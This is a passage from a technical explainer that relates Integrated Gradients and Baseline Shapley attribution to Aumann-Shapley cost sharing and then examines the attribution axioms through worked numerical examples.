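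With two pieces per feature in the running example, each piece of x1 raises x1 by 1/2, and each piece of x2 raises x2 by 1. The first piece of x1 to arrive increases x1² from 0 to 1/4, and the second increases it from 1/4 to 1. Each piece of x1 contributes its increase in x1² multiplied by the value of x2 when it arrives. The four pieces can arrive in 24 orders, but pieces of the same feature are interchangeable, so there are six equally likely patterns.

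| Order of arrival | First piece of x1 adds | Next piece of x1 adds | Total for x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x1, x2, x2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x2, x1, x2 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| x1, x2, x2, x1 | 0 | 3/2 | 3/2 |
| x2, x1, x1, x2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| x2, x1, x2, x1 | 1/4 | 3/2 | 7/4 |
| x2, x2, x1, x1 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 |

The totals add up to 7, so the share of x1 is 7/6. The remaining 5/6 goes to x2.

The same calculation works for k pieces per feature. The i-th piece of x1 to arrive increases x1² from (i − 1)²/k² to i²/k², a rise of (2i − 1)/k². To find its average contribution, we need the average value of x2 at that moment. The k pieces of x1 divide the order into k + 1 gaps, and each piece of x2 is equally likely to fall into any of them. Exactly i of these gaps come before the i-th piece of x1, so on average x2 has reached 2i/(k + 1). Multiplying and adding up gives

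share of x1 = Σ (2i − 1)/k² · 2i/(k + 1) = 4/3 − 1/(3k)

where i runs from 1 to k. As k grows, the share tends to 4/3, the attribution that Integrated Gradients gives x1.

| Pieces per feature, k | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Spread at the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.167 | 0.833 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.300 | 0.700 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 1.330 | 0.670 | 0.035 |
| Limit | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0 |

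The last column explains the limit. It gives the standard deviation of the fraction of x1 that has arrived when half of all the pieces have arrived. With one piece per feature, x1 is either entirely present or entirely absent at that point. With a hundred pieces per feature, between 40% and 60% of x1 has arrived in nearly every order, and therefore between 40% and 60% of x2. Similarly, half the balls drawn from a large, well-mixed urn will have nearly the same proportions as the whole urn.

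Each order is a staircase walk through a grid from the baseline to the input. A walk with one step per feature follows the edges of the box between the two points. With many small steps per feature, almost all the walks stay close to the box's diagonal, the straight line that Integrated Gradients uses. Each marginal contribution is then approximately the slope of F near the diagonal times a small change in one feature, so for a smooth function the sum of the contributions tends to the integral.

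This happens only if every feature is finely divided. If x1 stayed whole while x2 were split into a thousand pieces, x1 would be added at a random moment, when x2 had on average reached half its final value. x1 would then contribute 1 on average, the same as when both features are whole.

### Games with a continuum of players

Aumann and Shapley studied the limit itself. Their games, which they called non-atomic, have infinitely many players, and no single player has any weight, just as a single point has no length. *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (Aumann and Shapley, 1968) defines the value of such a game by axioms that include symmetry, linearity and positivity, and derives an explicit formula for one class of games. Their 1974 book, *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, contains the full theory.

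For a model, each feature's change becomes a whole population of tiny players. A group S may contain a fraction q1 of the first population, q2 of the second, and so on. Its worth depends only on these fractions:

v(S) = f(q1, ..., qn) = F(x1' + q1·(x1 − x1'), ..., xn' + qn·(xn − xn')) − F(x')

Because a single player has no weight, the value assigns a number to each group of players, and the number for a combination of separate groups is the sum of their numbers. Efficiency requires the number for the group of all players to equal that group's worth. Symmetry means that the value "does not depend on how the players are named" (Aumann and Shapley, quoted in *Functional relevance based on the continuous Shapley value*, 2024). Aumann and Shapley proved that, under suitable assumptions about the class of games, only one value is efficient, symmetric and linear.

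The formula follows the intuition of the urn. *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, a survey by the game theorist Abraham Neyman, describes a player's value as the expected marginal contribution to a "perfect sample" of all the players. A perfect sample of size t contains exactly the fraction t of every population, and t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. In terms of f, the sample is the point (t, ..., t), so the value of population i as a whole is

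∫₀¹ ∂f/∂qi (t, ..., t) dt

When qi increases by a small amount, feature i changes by xi − xi' times that amount. By the chain rule, ∂f/∂qi = (xi − xi')·∂F/∂xi, where ∂F/∂xi is evaluated at x' + t·(x − x'). Substituting this into the diagonal formula gives the definition of Integrated Gradients.

The theorem requires f to be smooth enough. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) checks the conditions for neural operators, which are networks whose input is an entire function, such as a field over a region of space. The players are the points of the region. The paper describes each group of points by m weighted volumes and shows that a single point adds nothing to any of them. It also shows that the change in the output is a continuously differentiable function of the m volumes and is zero when they are all zero. These facts place the game in a class called pNA, where Aumann and Shapley's theorem guarantees exactly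 one value, given by the diagonal formula.

### From telephone bills to prices

The theory was first used in practice to set telephone rates. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, considered an organisation that buys telephone service in bulk and has to recover the cost from many small users. They wanted rates that were fair and covered the whole cost, and obtained them from the value of a non-atomic game. Cornell University adopted the method for its internal billing. Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984) later proposed pricing freight the same way, so that the price for each destination reflects how much a unit of cargo there contributes to the total transport cost.

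Two 1982 papers, Billera and Heath's *Allocation of Shared Costs* and Mirman and Tauman's *Demand Compatible Equitable Cost Sharing Prices*, independently showed that cost-sharing prices can be derived without the theory of infinite games. Both start from a cost function C, where C(q1, ..., qn) is the cost of producing quantities q1 to qn of n goods, and prove that only one way of setting prices meets a short list of requirements. Mirman and Tauman stress that their axioms involve only costs and quantities, not games. They also prove that an equilibrium exists when consumers respond to the prices. This part of the theory has no counterpart in attribution, because features don't change in response to their attributions.

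Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, give another proof of the result and set out the requirements as five axioms:

- Rescaling: the price per tonne is a thousand times the price per kilogram, so the choice of unit doesn't affect anyone's bill.
- Consistency: goods that play the same part in the cost have the same price. If red and blue cars cost the same to make and only the total number of cars matters, both colours must have the price of a car.
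- Additivity: if the cost is the sum of labour and materials, each price is the sum of the price for labour and the price for materials.
- Positivity: if producing more never lowers the cost, no price is negative.
- Cost sharing: prices multiplied by quantities add up to the total cost.

For continuously differentiable cost functions with C(0) = 0, exactly one rule satisfies all five. When the quantities produced are a = (a1, ..., an), it sets the price of good i at

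pi = ∫₀¹ ∂C/∂qi (t·a) dt

These are the Aumann-Shapley prices. Samet and Tauman suggest imagining that production grows from nothing to the quantities a, with the goods kept in the same proportions. The price of a good is its average marginal cost along the way.

The running example shows how the axioms determine the answer without any integral. Let C = x1²·x2 be the cost of producing two goods, with quantities (1, 2), and let s be the amount that good 1 has to pay. One can check by multiplying out that

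6·x1²·x2 + 2·(x1 + x2)³ + 6·x1³ = (2x1 + x2)³ + x2³

The axioms settle good 1's bill for each of the cubes:

1. The cost (x1 + x2)³ depends only on the total, so the goods are like red and blue cars. Three units cost 27 altogether, and good 1, with one unit, pays 9.
2. In (2x1 + x2)³, each unit of good 1 counts twice. If we measure good 1 in half-units, the quantities are 2 and 2, and good 1 pays half of 64, which is 32.
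3. Good 1 pays the whole of x1³, which is 1, and nothing towards x2³.

By additivity, the bills on the two sides of the identity must be equal, so 6s + 2·9 + 6·1 = 32 + 0. This gives s = 4/3, and the remaining 2/3 is charged to good 2.

Samet and Tauman's proof uses the same principle. Every polynomial is a combination of powers of weighted sums like these, and polynomials can approximate any continuously differentiable cost function together with its slopes. Positivity ensures that small changes in the slopes cause only small changes in prices, so the formula extends from polynomials to all continuously differentiable cost functions.

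The list doesn't include a rule that a good with no effect on the cost has a price of zero, although item 3 used one. Haimanko (2001), in *Cost sharing*, shows that this rule follows from consistency and rescaling. Suppose such a good has price p, and we replace it with two goods. One unit of the first counts as 0.3 units of the original, and one unit of the second counts as 0.7. By rescaling and consistency, their prices are 0.3p and 0.7p. But neither good affects the cost, so they are interchangeable and must have equal prices, which means p is zero.

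### What cost sharing adds to the other axioms

Samet and Tauman also work out which prices are possible without the cost-sharing axiom. The other four axioms allow any weighted average of marginal costs along the line from 0 to a, with the same non-negative weights for every cost function. Equal weights give the Aumann-Shapley prices. Putting all the weight on the endpoint a gives marginal cost prices, which are the slopes of the cost function at the quantities produced.

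For attribution, these two cases are Integrated Gradients and gradient times input with a baseline of zero. Both methods satisfy the first four axioms, but gradient times input fails the requirement that the bills cover exactly the cost. In the running example, charging marginal cost prices would bring in 6 for goods that cost 2 to make.

Strengthening positivity also leads to marginal costs. Suppose we require prices to be nonnegative whenever the cost is nondecreasing near a, whatever it does at smaller quantities. Only marginal cost prices and their multiples satisfy both this requirement and the first three axioms. The stronger requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the model responds to small changes, but it makes less sense for someone who wants to explain the whole change from the baseline, because that also depends on how the model behaves earlier along the line.

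The 1982 theorems assume smooth costs, but a firm that always chooses its cheapest production method usually has a cost function with kinks. Haimanko extends the prices to piecewise linear costs. At each point of the line, he nudges the quantities in a random direction, takes the slope on that side of the kink, and averages over the directions. He proves that this is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms for nondecreasing piecewise linear costs. The rule also works for max(x1, x2) at (1, 1), where the straight path stays on a kink. Random nudges fall on each side half the time, so each feature gets 1/2, as it does with softplus smoothing.

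### Translating costs into predictions

To move from costs to predictions, we shift the model so that the baseline x' becomes the point of zero demand. The shifted function is H(z) = F(x' + z) − F(x'), where z is the change in the features from the baseline. H is zero when z is zero, as a cost function must be.

| Cost sharing | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Quantity demanded of good i | Change in feature i, xi − xi' |
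| No demand for anything | The baseline x' |
| Cost function C | Shifted function H |
| Total cost C(a) | Change in output, F(x) − F(x') |
| Price of one unit of good i | Average slope for feature i along the straight line |
| Cost share, price times quantity | Attribution to feature i |

Cost sharing and attribution still differ in two ways. Nobody demands a negative quantity, but a feature can fall from baseline to input. Economists also usually assume that costs never fall as production grows, whereas a model's output can fall as a feature rises. Sundararajan and Najmi handle the first difference by reversing the sign of features that fall. For the second, they add a linear function steep enough to make the model nondecreasing, then subtract that function's shares. For F = −x1·x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), adding x1 + x2 gives x1 + x2 − x1·x2, which is nondecreasing between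 the two points and has cost shares of 1/2 each. Subtracting the shares of x1 + x2, which are 1 each, leaves attributions of −1/2 and −1/2. This works for any attribution method that satisfies linearity and doesn't depend on the features' units. Whether it also extends the economists' uniqueness theorems to neural networks is disputed.

For a smooth function, the exact integral equals the Aumann-Shapley cost share of H for the demands x − x'. The result becomes approximate when software replaces the integral with a finite sum, or when someone divides the features into a finite number of pieces. In the running example, a sum over ten right endpoints gives x1 an attribution of 1.540, and dividing each feature into ten pieces gives 1.300. Both tend to 4/3 as the number of terms or pieces grows. The Baseline Shapley value is 1, so Integrated Gradients is not a quick way to approximate Baseline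 Shapley.

### The case for each answer

Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley on the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path, x2 is always three times x1, so the minimum is always x1, and Integrated Gradients gives the attributions (1, 0). With Baseline Shapley, whichever feature changes first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so averaging over both orders gives (1/2, 1/2). They consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

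To illustrate the disagreement, let x1 be the number of left gloves and x2 the number of right gloves, so that min(x1, x2) is the number of complete pairs. One left glove and three right gloves make one pair. Two of the right gloves are surplus, and making more pairs would require more left gloves, which is the reasoning behind (1, 0). But without any right gloves there would be no pair, so someone who owned all three could demand half of the pair's value, which supports (1/2, 1/2).

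The answer depends on who counts as a player. Suppose four people each own one glove, one left and three right, and a pair is worth 1. The owner of the left glove completes a pair unless he arrives first, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so his Shapley value is 3/4 and the other three split the remaining 1/4. If the numbers of left and right gloves grow in the same proportion and each glove still has its own owner, the left gloves' combined share of the total value approaches 1.

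A related argument for Integrated Gradients uses functions that depend only on the sum of their inputs. Sundararajan and Najmi consider (x1 + x2)³ at the input (5, 1), where the output rises from 0 to 216. Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, in proportion to the features' values, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. Suppose x1 is a person's wages from five equally paid jobs and x2 is her other income. If the data instead have a column for each job, the six features are interchangeable and Baseline Shapley gives each one 36. The wages then receive 180 in total instead of 170, although neither the person nor the prediction has changed. Integrated Gradients gives the wages 180 in both cases.

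Economists care about this problem because people can exploit it. Here, five users who buy one unit each could save 10 by merging into a single customer, and the sixth user would pay the difference. In *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method*, Sprumont (2005) studies goods that come in whole units and treats every unit as a player, so the number of customers sharing the units makes no difference. His earlier working paper, *Aumann-Shapley Pricing* (2004), shows that additivity, the dummy axiom and a rule against profitable merging or splitting together characterise this method.

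The function min(x1, x2) also provides an argument for Baseline Shapley. With x2 fixed at 3, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole minimum to x1 as long as x1 is below 3. As x1 rises from 2.9 to 3.1, x2 becomes the smaller feature and the attribution to x1 drops from 2.9 to 0, even though the output never falls. Under Baseline Shapley, the attribution to x1 rises from 1.45 to 1.5. Sundararajan and Najmi define demand monotonicity as the property that raising a feature should not lower its attribution if the output never falls as that feature rises. They use this property to characterise Baseline Shapley.

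For min(x1, x2) at the input (5, 1), the same two researchers report Baseline Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5, which they interpret as x1 tending to raise the minimum and x2 tending to lower it. Their own definition gives 1/2 each, because adding the variables in either order never lowers the output from its starting value of 0.

The two methods also evaluate the model on different inputs. For a photograph with a black baseline, Integrated Gradients uses darker versions of the same picture, while Baseline Shapley uses pictures in which some pixels are black and the rest have their original brightness. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these mixtures can produce misleading attributions because they may look unlike anything in the training data. For yes-or-no features, Baseline Shapley has the advantage. If a heart disease model was trained on patients who smoke and patients who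 don't, its output for a patient halfway between the two has no clear meaning, and Baseline Shapley never needs that output. Baseline Shapley seems the better choice when features switch on and off, and Integrated Gradients when they vary by degrees and any division of them into units would be arbitrary.

### Owen's multilinear extension

In 1972 the game theorist Guillermo Owen found a way to obtain the ordinary Shapley value from an integral along the diagonal. Suppose each player i joins independently with probability qi. The expected worth of the group that forms is

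M(q1, ..., qn) = Σ_S v(S) · (product of qi over players in S) · (product of 1 − qi over the others)

This function is the multilinear extension of the game. It equals v at the corners, where every probability is 0 or 1, and it is linear in each qi when the others stay fixed. Its partial derivative with respect to qi is player i's expected marginal contribution to the random group formed by the others.

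Owen's result is that

φi = ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂qi (t, ..., t) dt

To see why, suppose each player arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, so that all orders are equally likely. If player i arrives at time t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t, so player i's expected marginal contribution is ∂M/∂qi at the point (t, ..., t). Averaging this over t gives the Shapley value.

In the running example, the output changes only if both features change, so M = 2·q1·q2. Both partial derivatives equal 2t on the diagonal, so each integrates to 1. Integrated Gradients uses the shifted model itself, f = 2·q1²·q2, in place of M, and the integrals are then 4/3 and 2/3.

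Baseline Shapley is therefore Integrated Gradients applied to M instead of to the model. The two methods differ in what they use between the corners. Halfway along the diagonal, Integrated Gradients uses the photograph at half brightness, while Owen's extension uses the model's average output over all pictures in which each pixel is either black or at its original brightness.

Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley agree whenever the shifted model is multilinear, as it is for x1·x2. They also agree when the model is a sum of functions of single features, even if those functions are nonlinear, because each feature then changes the output by the same amount whatever the others do. For a monomial with a baseline of zero, the output stays at zero until every feature in it is present, so Baseline Shapley divides the output equally. Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents.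 The attributions are therefore the same for x1²·x2² but differ for x1²·x2. Trained networks rarely fit any of these descriptions, so the two methods will probably give different attributions for them.

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Exact Baseline Shapley requires the model's output for every combination of present and absent features, which is 2^n evaluations. The diabetes data that Sundararajan and Najmi use has ten features and needs only 1,024 evaluations, but twenty features already need about a million. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features and therefore 10,000! orders. Different orders share many of the same combinations, so the exact calculation needs 2^10,000 evaluations rather than 10,000!, but that is still infeasible.

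In practice, one can estimate Baseline Shapley by averaging over a random sample of orders. For the same image, a single order takes 10,000 calls to the model, whereas Integrated Gradients usually needed 20 to 300 gradient calls in the 2017 experiments. Each gradient call also needs a backward pass, but that offsets only a small part of the difference. Treating blocks of pixels as single features greatly reduces the number of calls Baseline Shapley needs, but the attributions become coarser and depend on how one draws the blocks. Baseline Shapley needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for models without useful gradients, such as ensembles of decision trees, where Integrated Gradients can't be used.

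## The axioms and what each one rules out

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that tests the attribution method alone. One common test alters the pixels with the largest attributions and measures how far the score drops. A large drop may mean that the method found the important pixels, or that the training data contained no pictures damaged in this way. Another test measures how much of the attribution lies inside a box drawn around the object. In one photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also highlighted pixels on the leaf, which this test would count as an error even if the network used the leaf.

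An axiom avoids this difficulty because we can prove that a method satisfies it without running any model. Sarpong and Commey point out that "Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness" is a theorem, so it holds for every dataset and architecture. But the proof doesn't show that completeness is worth having, so each axiom also needs a justification. In the formal statements, Ai(x, x', F) is the attribution of feature i for the input x, the baseline x' and the model F.

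### Completeness and Sensitivity(a)

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x'), the change in the output. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because of the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the path. Gradient times input does not satisfy it in the running example.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that completeness lets us interpret the size of an attribution as the amount the feature contributed to the change in output from the baseline, and its sign as the direction of that contribution. Completeness matters most when people use the output as a quantity. If a model sets insurance premiums, for example, attributions in dollars should add up to the difference between the customer's premium and the baseline premium. An exact total is less important when only the top label matters.

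Sensitivity(a) requires that if x and x' differ only in feature i, and F(x) ≠ F(x'), then Ai(x, x', F) is not zero. Gradients fail this requirement when the function has flattened out at the input, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has at x = 2. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input, can fail for the same reason if it samples only the flat region.

Guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks fail Sensitivity(a) even where the function is not flat. Both pass a signal backwards through the network and discard it at a ReLU if it is negative. Take the network

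f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

with x1 = 3. Raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1, but the signal that reaches ReLU(x2) is negative. Both methods discard it, so x2 gets zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues write that completeness implies Sensitivity(a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the implication holds for monotone path methods but not for all attribution methods. On a monotone path, a feature that starts and ends at the same value stays constant, so its attribution is zero. If only one feature differs between the baseline and the input, completeness therefore gives that feature the whole change in the model's output.

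A method can satisfy completeness and still credit the change in output to the wrong feature. For example, a method that always credits the whole change to x1 satisfies completeness, but it gives x2 zero even when only x2 has changed. A path method can also credit the wrong feature if its path isn't monotone. Let F = x1·(1 − x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), so that F rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the path raises x2 to 1, then raises x1 to 1, and finally lowers x2 back to 0. The output stays at 0 until the last stretch, where only x2 changes. So x1 gets 0 and x2 gets 1, even though x2 ends where it began.

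### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance requires two networks that return the same output for every input to have the same attributions. Integrated Gradients satisfies this because it uses only the gradient of F, which doesn't depend on how the network computes F. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the axiom by noting that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so two training runs can end with different parameters but the same function. It would be strange to explain the resulting networks' predictions differently.

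DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation work backwards through the network's units. The Rescale version of DeepLIFT divides the change in each unit's output between baseline and input by the change in its input, then multiplies these ratios together as backpropagation does with derivatives. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the network's output and passes it back, dividing each unit's amount among the units that feed it in proportion to what each adds to that unit's summed input.

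To show that these methods can depend on the implementation, Sundararajan and colleagues compare the network f above with

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

If x1 is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLUs are equal. If x1 is below 1, neither expression is positive, so both networks return 0. The networks therefore compute the same function. Their output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

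Integrated Gradients follows the path (3t, t). The output is zero up to t = 1/2, after which the partial derivatives are 1 and −1, so the attributions for both networks are 3·1/2 = 1.5 and 1·(−1/2) = −0.5.

DeepLIFT gives different attributions because the constant 1 enters at different places:

- In f, the sum inside the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1, while the output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1/2, and it applies to both features. x1 adds 3 to the sum and x2 subtracts 1, so they get 1.5 and −0.5.
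- In g, x1 − 1 rises from −1 to 2 and its ReLU from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/3 that applies only to x1. The outer ReLU has a ratio of 1. The attributions are 3·2/3 = 2 and −1.

For layer-wise relevance propagation, the result depends on whether the constants receive a share of the output.

| Method | Attributions for f | Attributions for g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
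| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Relevance propagation, no share for constants | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Relevance propagation, with a share for constants | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Sundararajan and colleagues report that both methods give different attributions for the two networks. For relevance propagation, this is true only if the constants receive no attribution. If they do, the method reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network, so it doesn't depend on the implementation. But the attributions to the inputs then add up to 2 instead of 1, because the constant receives the remaining −1.

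"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) traces the problem to the chain rule, which it says holds for derivatives but not in general for ratios of finite changes. The inequality it gives to show this is actually an equality, because the change in the intermediate quantity cancels. The problem arises only when several features feed into a unit, because the unit's ratio then describes their joint change, which can be divided among them in more than one way.

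Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value one layer at a time, has the same weakness. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate it with x1·x2·x3, where every feature rises from 0 to 1. If the network computes x1·x2 first, the attributions are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it computes x2·x3 first, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley give each feature 1/3 in both cases.

The axiom is reasonable for explaining how a network's inputs contribute to its output. An engineer who wants to repair or compress a particular network may instead want an explanation that depends on how the network computes its output.

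### Dummy

The dummy axiom requires Ai(x, x', F) = 0 whenever F does not depend on feature i. Integrated Gradients satisfies it because the partial derivative for such a feature is zero everywhere on the path.

SHAP can violate the axiom that features the model doesn't use get zero attribution. This can happen when SHAP estimates the model's average output from cases in the data that share the known feature values. Sundararajan and Najmi tested this on a linear model of diabetes progression that uses only three of its ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. SHAP still gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. This could mislead someone checking that a model ignores a protected characteristic such as sex.

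This violation of the dummy axiom is most extreme when a patient shares no exact feature value with anyone else in the data. Any single feature then identifies the patient, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole change in the prediction. Averaging over all orders gives every feature the same attribution, whatever the model does. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. SHAP satisfies the dummy axiom if it instead draws the missing features independently of the known ones.

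### Symmetry and units

The symmetry-preserving axiom requires xi and xj to receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes F and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline (xi = xj and xi' = xj'). Integrated Gradients satisfies it because the two features stay equal along the straight line from baseline to input, and F has equal partial derivatives with respect to them wherever they are equal. Changing x1 first and then x2 fails the axiom, because for x1·x2 from (0, 0) to (1, 1) it attributes 0 to x1 and 1 to x2. Deep SHAP also fails it in the three-feature example.

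This requirement is hard to object to, but it applies only when two features are exactly interchangeable and their values are equal to each other in both the input and the baseline. Few pairs of features in a trained network meet these conditions.

Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when someone changes a feature's units or zero point. Let T replace xi with c·xi + d, where c is not zero, and leave the other features alone. The axiom is

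A(x, x', F) = A(T(x), T(x'), F∘T⁻¹)

where F∘T⁻¹ first converts the feature back to its old units and then applies F. Lundstrom and colleagues note that some earlier papers wrote F∘T by mistake. That version would fail even for F(x) = x with a baseline of 0. Doubling the numbers would turn an input of 1 into 2 and the model into 2x, so the attribution would go from 1 to 4.

Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom that changing a feature's units must not change its attribution, provided the baseline is converted too. If the conversion multiplies the feature's change from the baseline by c, it divides the slope by c, and the path remains straight. Suppose a model's output equals the temperature in Celsius, the input is 20 °C and the baseline is 0 °C. The attribution is 20. In Fahrenheit, the input is 68, the baseline is 32 and the slope is 5/9, so the attribution is still (68 − 32)·5/9 = 20.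 Gradient times input gives 20 in Celsius but 68·5/9, about 37.8, in Fahrenheit.

This works only if one converts the baseline too. Software that uses zero as the baseline for every feature would compare the input with 0 °F, and Integrated Gradients would also give 37.8.

The axiom also doesn't cover non-linear changes of scale, which can change the attributions a lot. If x1 in the running example, F = x1²·x2, is the side of a square and the dataset records the area u = x1² instead, the same model becomes u·x2. The prediction is still 2, but Integrated Gradients now gives each feature 1 instead of 4/3 for x1 and 2/3 for x2. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 1 in both cases because it uses only the baseline and input values.

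### Linearity

Linearity requires that

Ai(x, x', αF + βG) = α·Ai(x, x', F) + β·Ai(x, x', G)

Linearity requires the attributions for a weighted sum of two models to equal the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom because derivatives and integrals are both linear. A heatmap of the absolute values of the partial derivatives violates it, because x1 gets a score of 1 for both F = x1 and G = −x1, but 0 for F + G, which is zero everywhere.

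Sundararajan and Najmi say that SHAP also fails linearity, but their example changes the list of features partway through. They explain the function y² using y alone and the function x using x alone, then explain y² + x using both. At the input (5, 5), y's attribution is 22.5 for y² and 0 for x, but 13.25 for the sum. If we use both features throughout, y's attribution is 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25.

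In cost sharing, linearity lets a firm bill its customers separately for labour and materials. A neural network's output is not already divided into parts like these, and one can write the network's function as a sum in infinitely many ways.

The closest equivalent in machine learning is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models. Under linearity, the ensemble's attributions are the averages of its members' attributions. If the ensemble averages probabilities, this holds for attributions of the probabilities but generally not for those of the logits. Sundararajan and Najmi also defend linearity more generally, arguing that an attribution forces a linear description on the model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has.

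Linearity becomes much more restrictive when combined with the dummy axiom. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that, for differentiable models, the attribution of feature i can then depend on F only through ∂F/∂xi. If F and G have the same partial derivative for feature i, then F − G doesn't depend on that feature. The dummy axiom makes the feature's attribution for F − G zero, so by linearity its attributions for F and G are equal.

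It follows that x1 must have the same attribution in the model x1 as in the model x1 + 1000·x2. This requirement makes sense if attributions measure contributions in the units of the output. But it excludes scores that express each feature's importance as a percentage of the total, and explanations that keep only the three most important features. A doctor might well prefer such an explanation, so linearity seems more convincing as a rule for dividing a total than as a requirement for every explanation.

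### Proportionality

Proportionality requires the attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and F depends only on the sum of the features, so that F(x) = G(x1 + ... + xn). Integrated Gradients satisfies this because all features have the same partial derivative at every point of the path, so each attribution is xi times the same average derivative. Baseline Shapley fails it, as the example of (x1 + x2)³ showed.

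Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend the axiom with the example of investors. If the return depends only on the total number of dollars invested, each investor's payout should be proportional to their stake. They concede that this seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models. A model's features often measure different things, such as age and blood pressure, whose sum has no meaning.

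Combining proportionality with affine scale invariance gives an argument better suited to explanation. In a logistic regression, the logit is a weighted sum of the features, and the probability depends only on that sum. If we rescale each feature by its weight, proportionality applies, so the attributions for the probability must be in the same ratio as the terms of the logit. For example, if the logit is 4·x1 + x2 and both features rise from 0 to 1, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.993. Integrated Gradients divides this increase into 0.395 and 0.099, a ratio of 4 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives 0.372 and 0.121, a ratio of about 3 to 1. Someone used to reading logistic regression coefficients would probably expect 4 to 1.

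The axiom is less convincing when one feature would have been enough on its own. Suppose a patient takes 5 units of one drug and 1 unit of an equivalent drug, and a single unit has the full effect. The model is min(x1 + x2, 1), and Integrated Gradients attributes 5/6 of the effect to the first drug and 1/6 to the second. Either dose alone would have had the full effect, which is a good reason to give them 1/2 each, as Baseline Shapley does.

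### Demand monotonicity and sudden jumps

Integrated Gradients fails demand monotonicity, the rule that raising a feature should not lower its attribution if the output never falls as that feature rises. In the earlier example, min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and x2 = 3, the attribution of x1 drops from 2.9 to 0 as x1 rises from 2.9 to 3.1. The attribution drops abruptly when x1 passes 3 because the slope with respect to x1 changes from 1 to 0 along the entire straight path.

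Lundstrom and colleagues show that such jumps can occur in networks with ReLU or max functions. For these networks, Integrated Gradients may fail to be Lipschitz continuous in the input, so there may be no limit on how fast the attributions change. Their example is |x1 − x2| with baseline (0, 0). At the inputs (1, 1 + ε/2) and (1, 1 − ε/2), the output is ε/2 both times, but the attribution of x1 is −1 at the first and 1 at the second, however small ε is.

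For smooth models, they prove a bound. Suppose the gradient of F is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, |∂F/∂xi| is never larger than M, and feature i ranges from ai to bi. If the input moves by a distance d, the attribution of feature i changes by at most

(M + L·(bi − ai)/2)·d

The term with M accounts for the change in xi − xi'. The term with L accounts for the shift of the path, which grows linearly from zero at the baseline to d at the input, so it averages d/2.

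Smoothing a model removes the jump but doesn't restore demand monotonicity. One can write min(x1, x2) as x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) and replace the ReLU with the softplus function sα, which approaches it as α grows. The smoothed function still rises with x1 everywhere, yet the attribution of x1 falls:

| Version of min(x1, x2), with x2 = 3 | Attribution at x1 = 2.9 | Attribution at x1 = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
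| Softplus, α = 10 | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Softplus, α = 100 | 2.70 | 0.21 |
| Original | 2.90 | 0 |

The fall is gradual for any fixed α, but it becomes steeper as α grows and the gradient changes faster near x1 = x2.

The jump also depends on the baseline. The kink in min(x1, x2) lies on the line x1 = x2, which passes through (0, 0), so a small change in the input can move the entire path from one side to the other. From the baseline (0, 1), only the end of the path lies beyond the kink when x1 is just above 3, so the attribution of x1 doesn't jump. It rises from 2.9 at x1 = 2.9 to 3 at x1 = 3, then falls gradually to 2.82 at x1 = 3.1. ReLU networks without constant terms are the worst case for a zero baseline. Their gradient is constant along the path, so Integrated Gradients equals gradient times input and can jump wherever the gradient does.

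Sundararajan and Najmi criticise SHAP for failing demand monotonicity, because a user may wrongly conclude that raising a feature lowers the output. The same criticism applies to Integrated Gradients. Suppose a loan model never lowers an applicant's score when her income rises. She applies again after a pay rise, with everything else unchanged, and the attribution to income drops to zero. One can defend the zero by saying that income no longer limits her score, but she may reasonably think that the pay rise counted against her.

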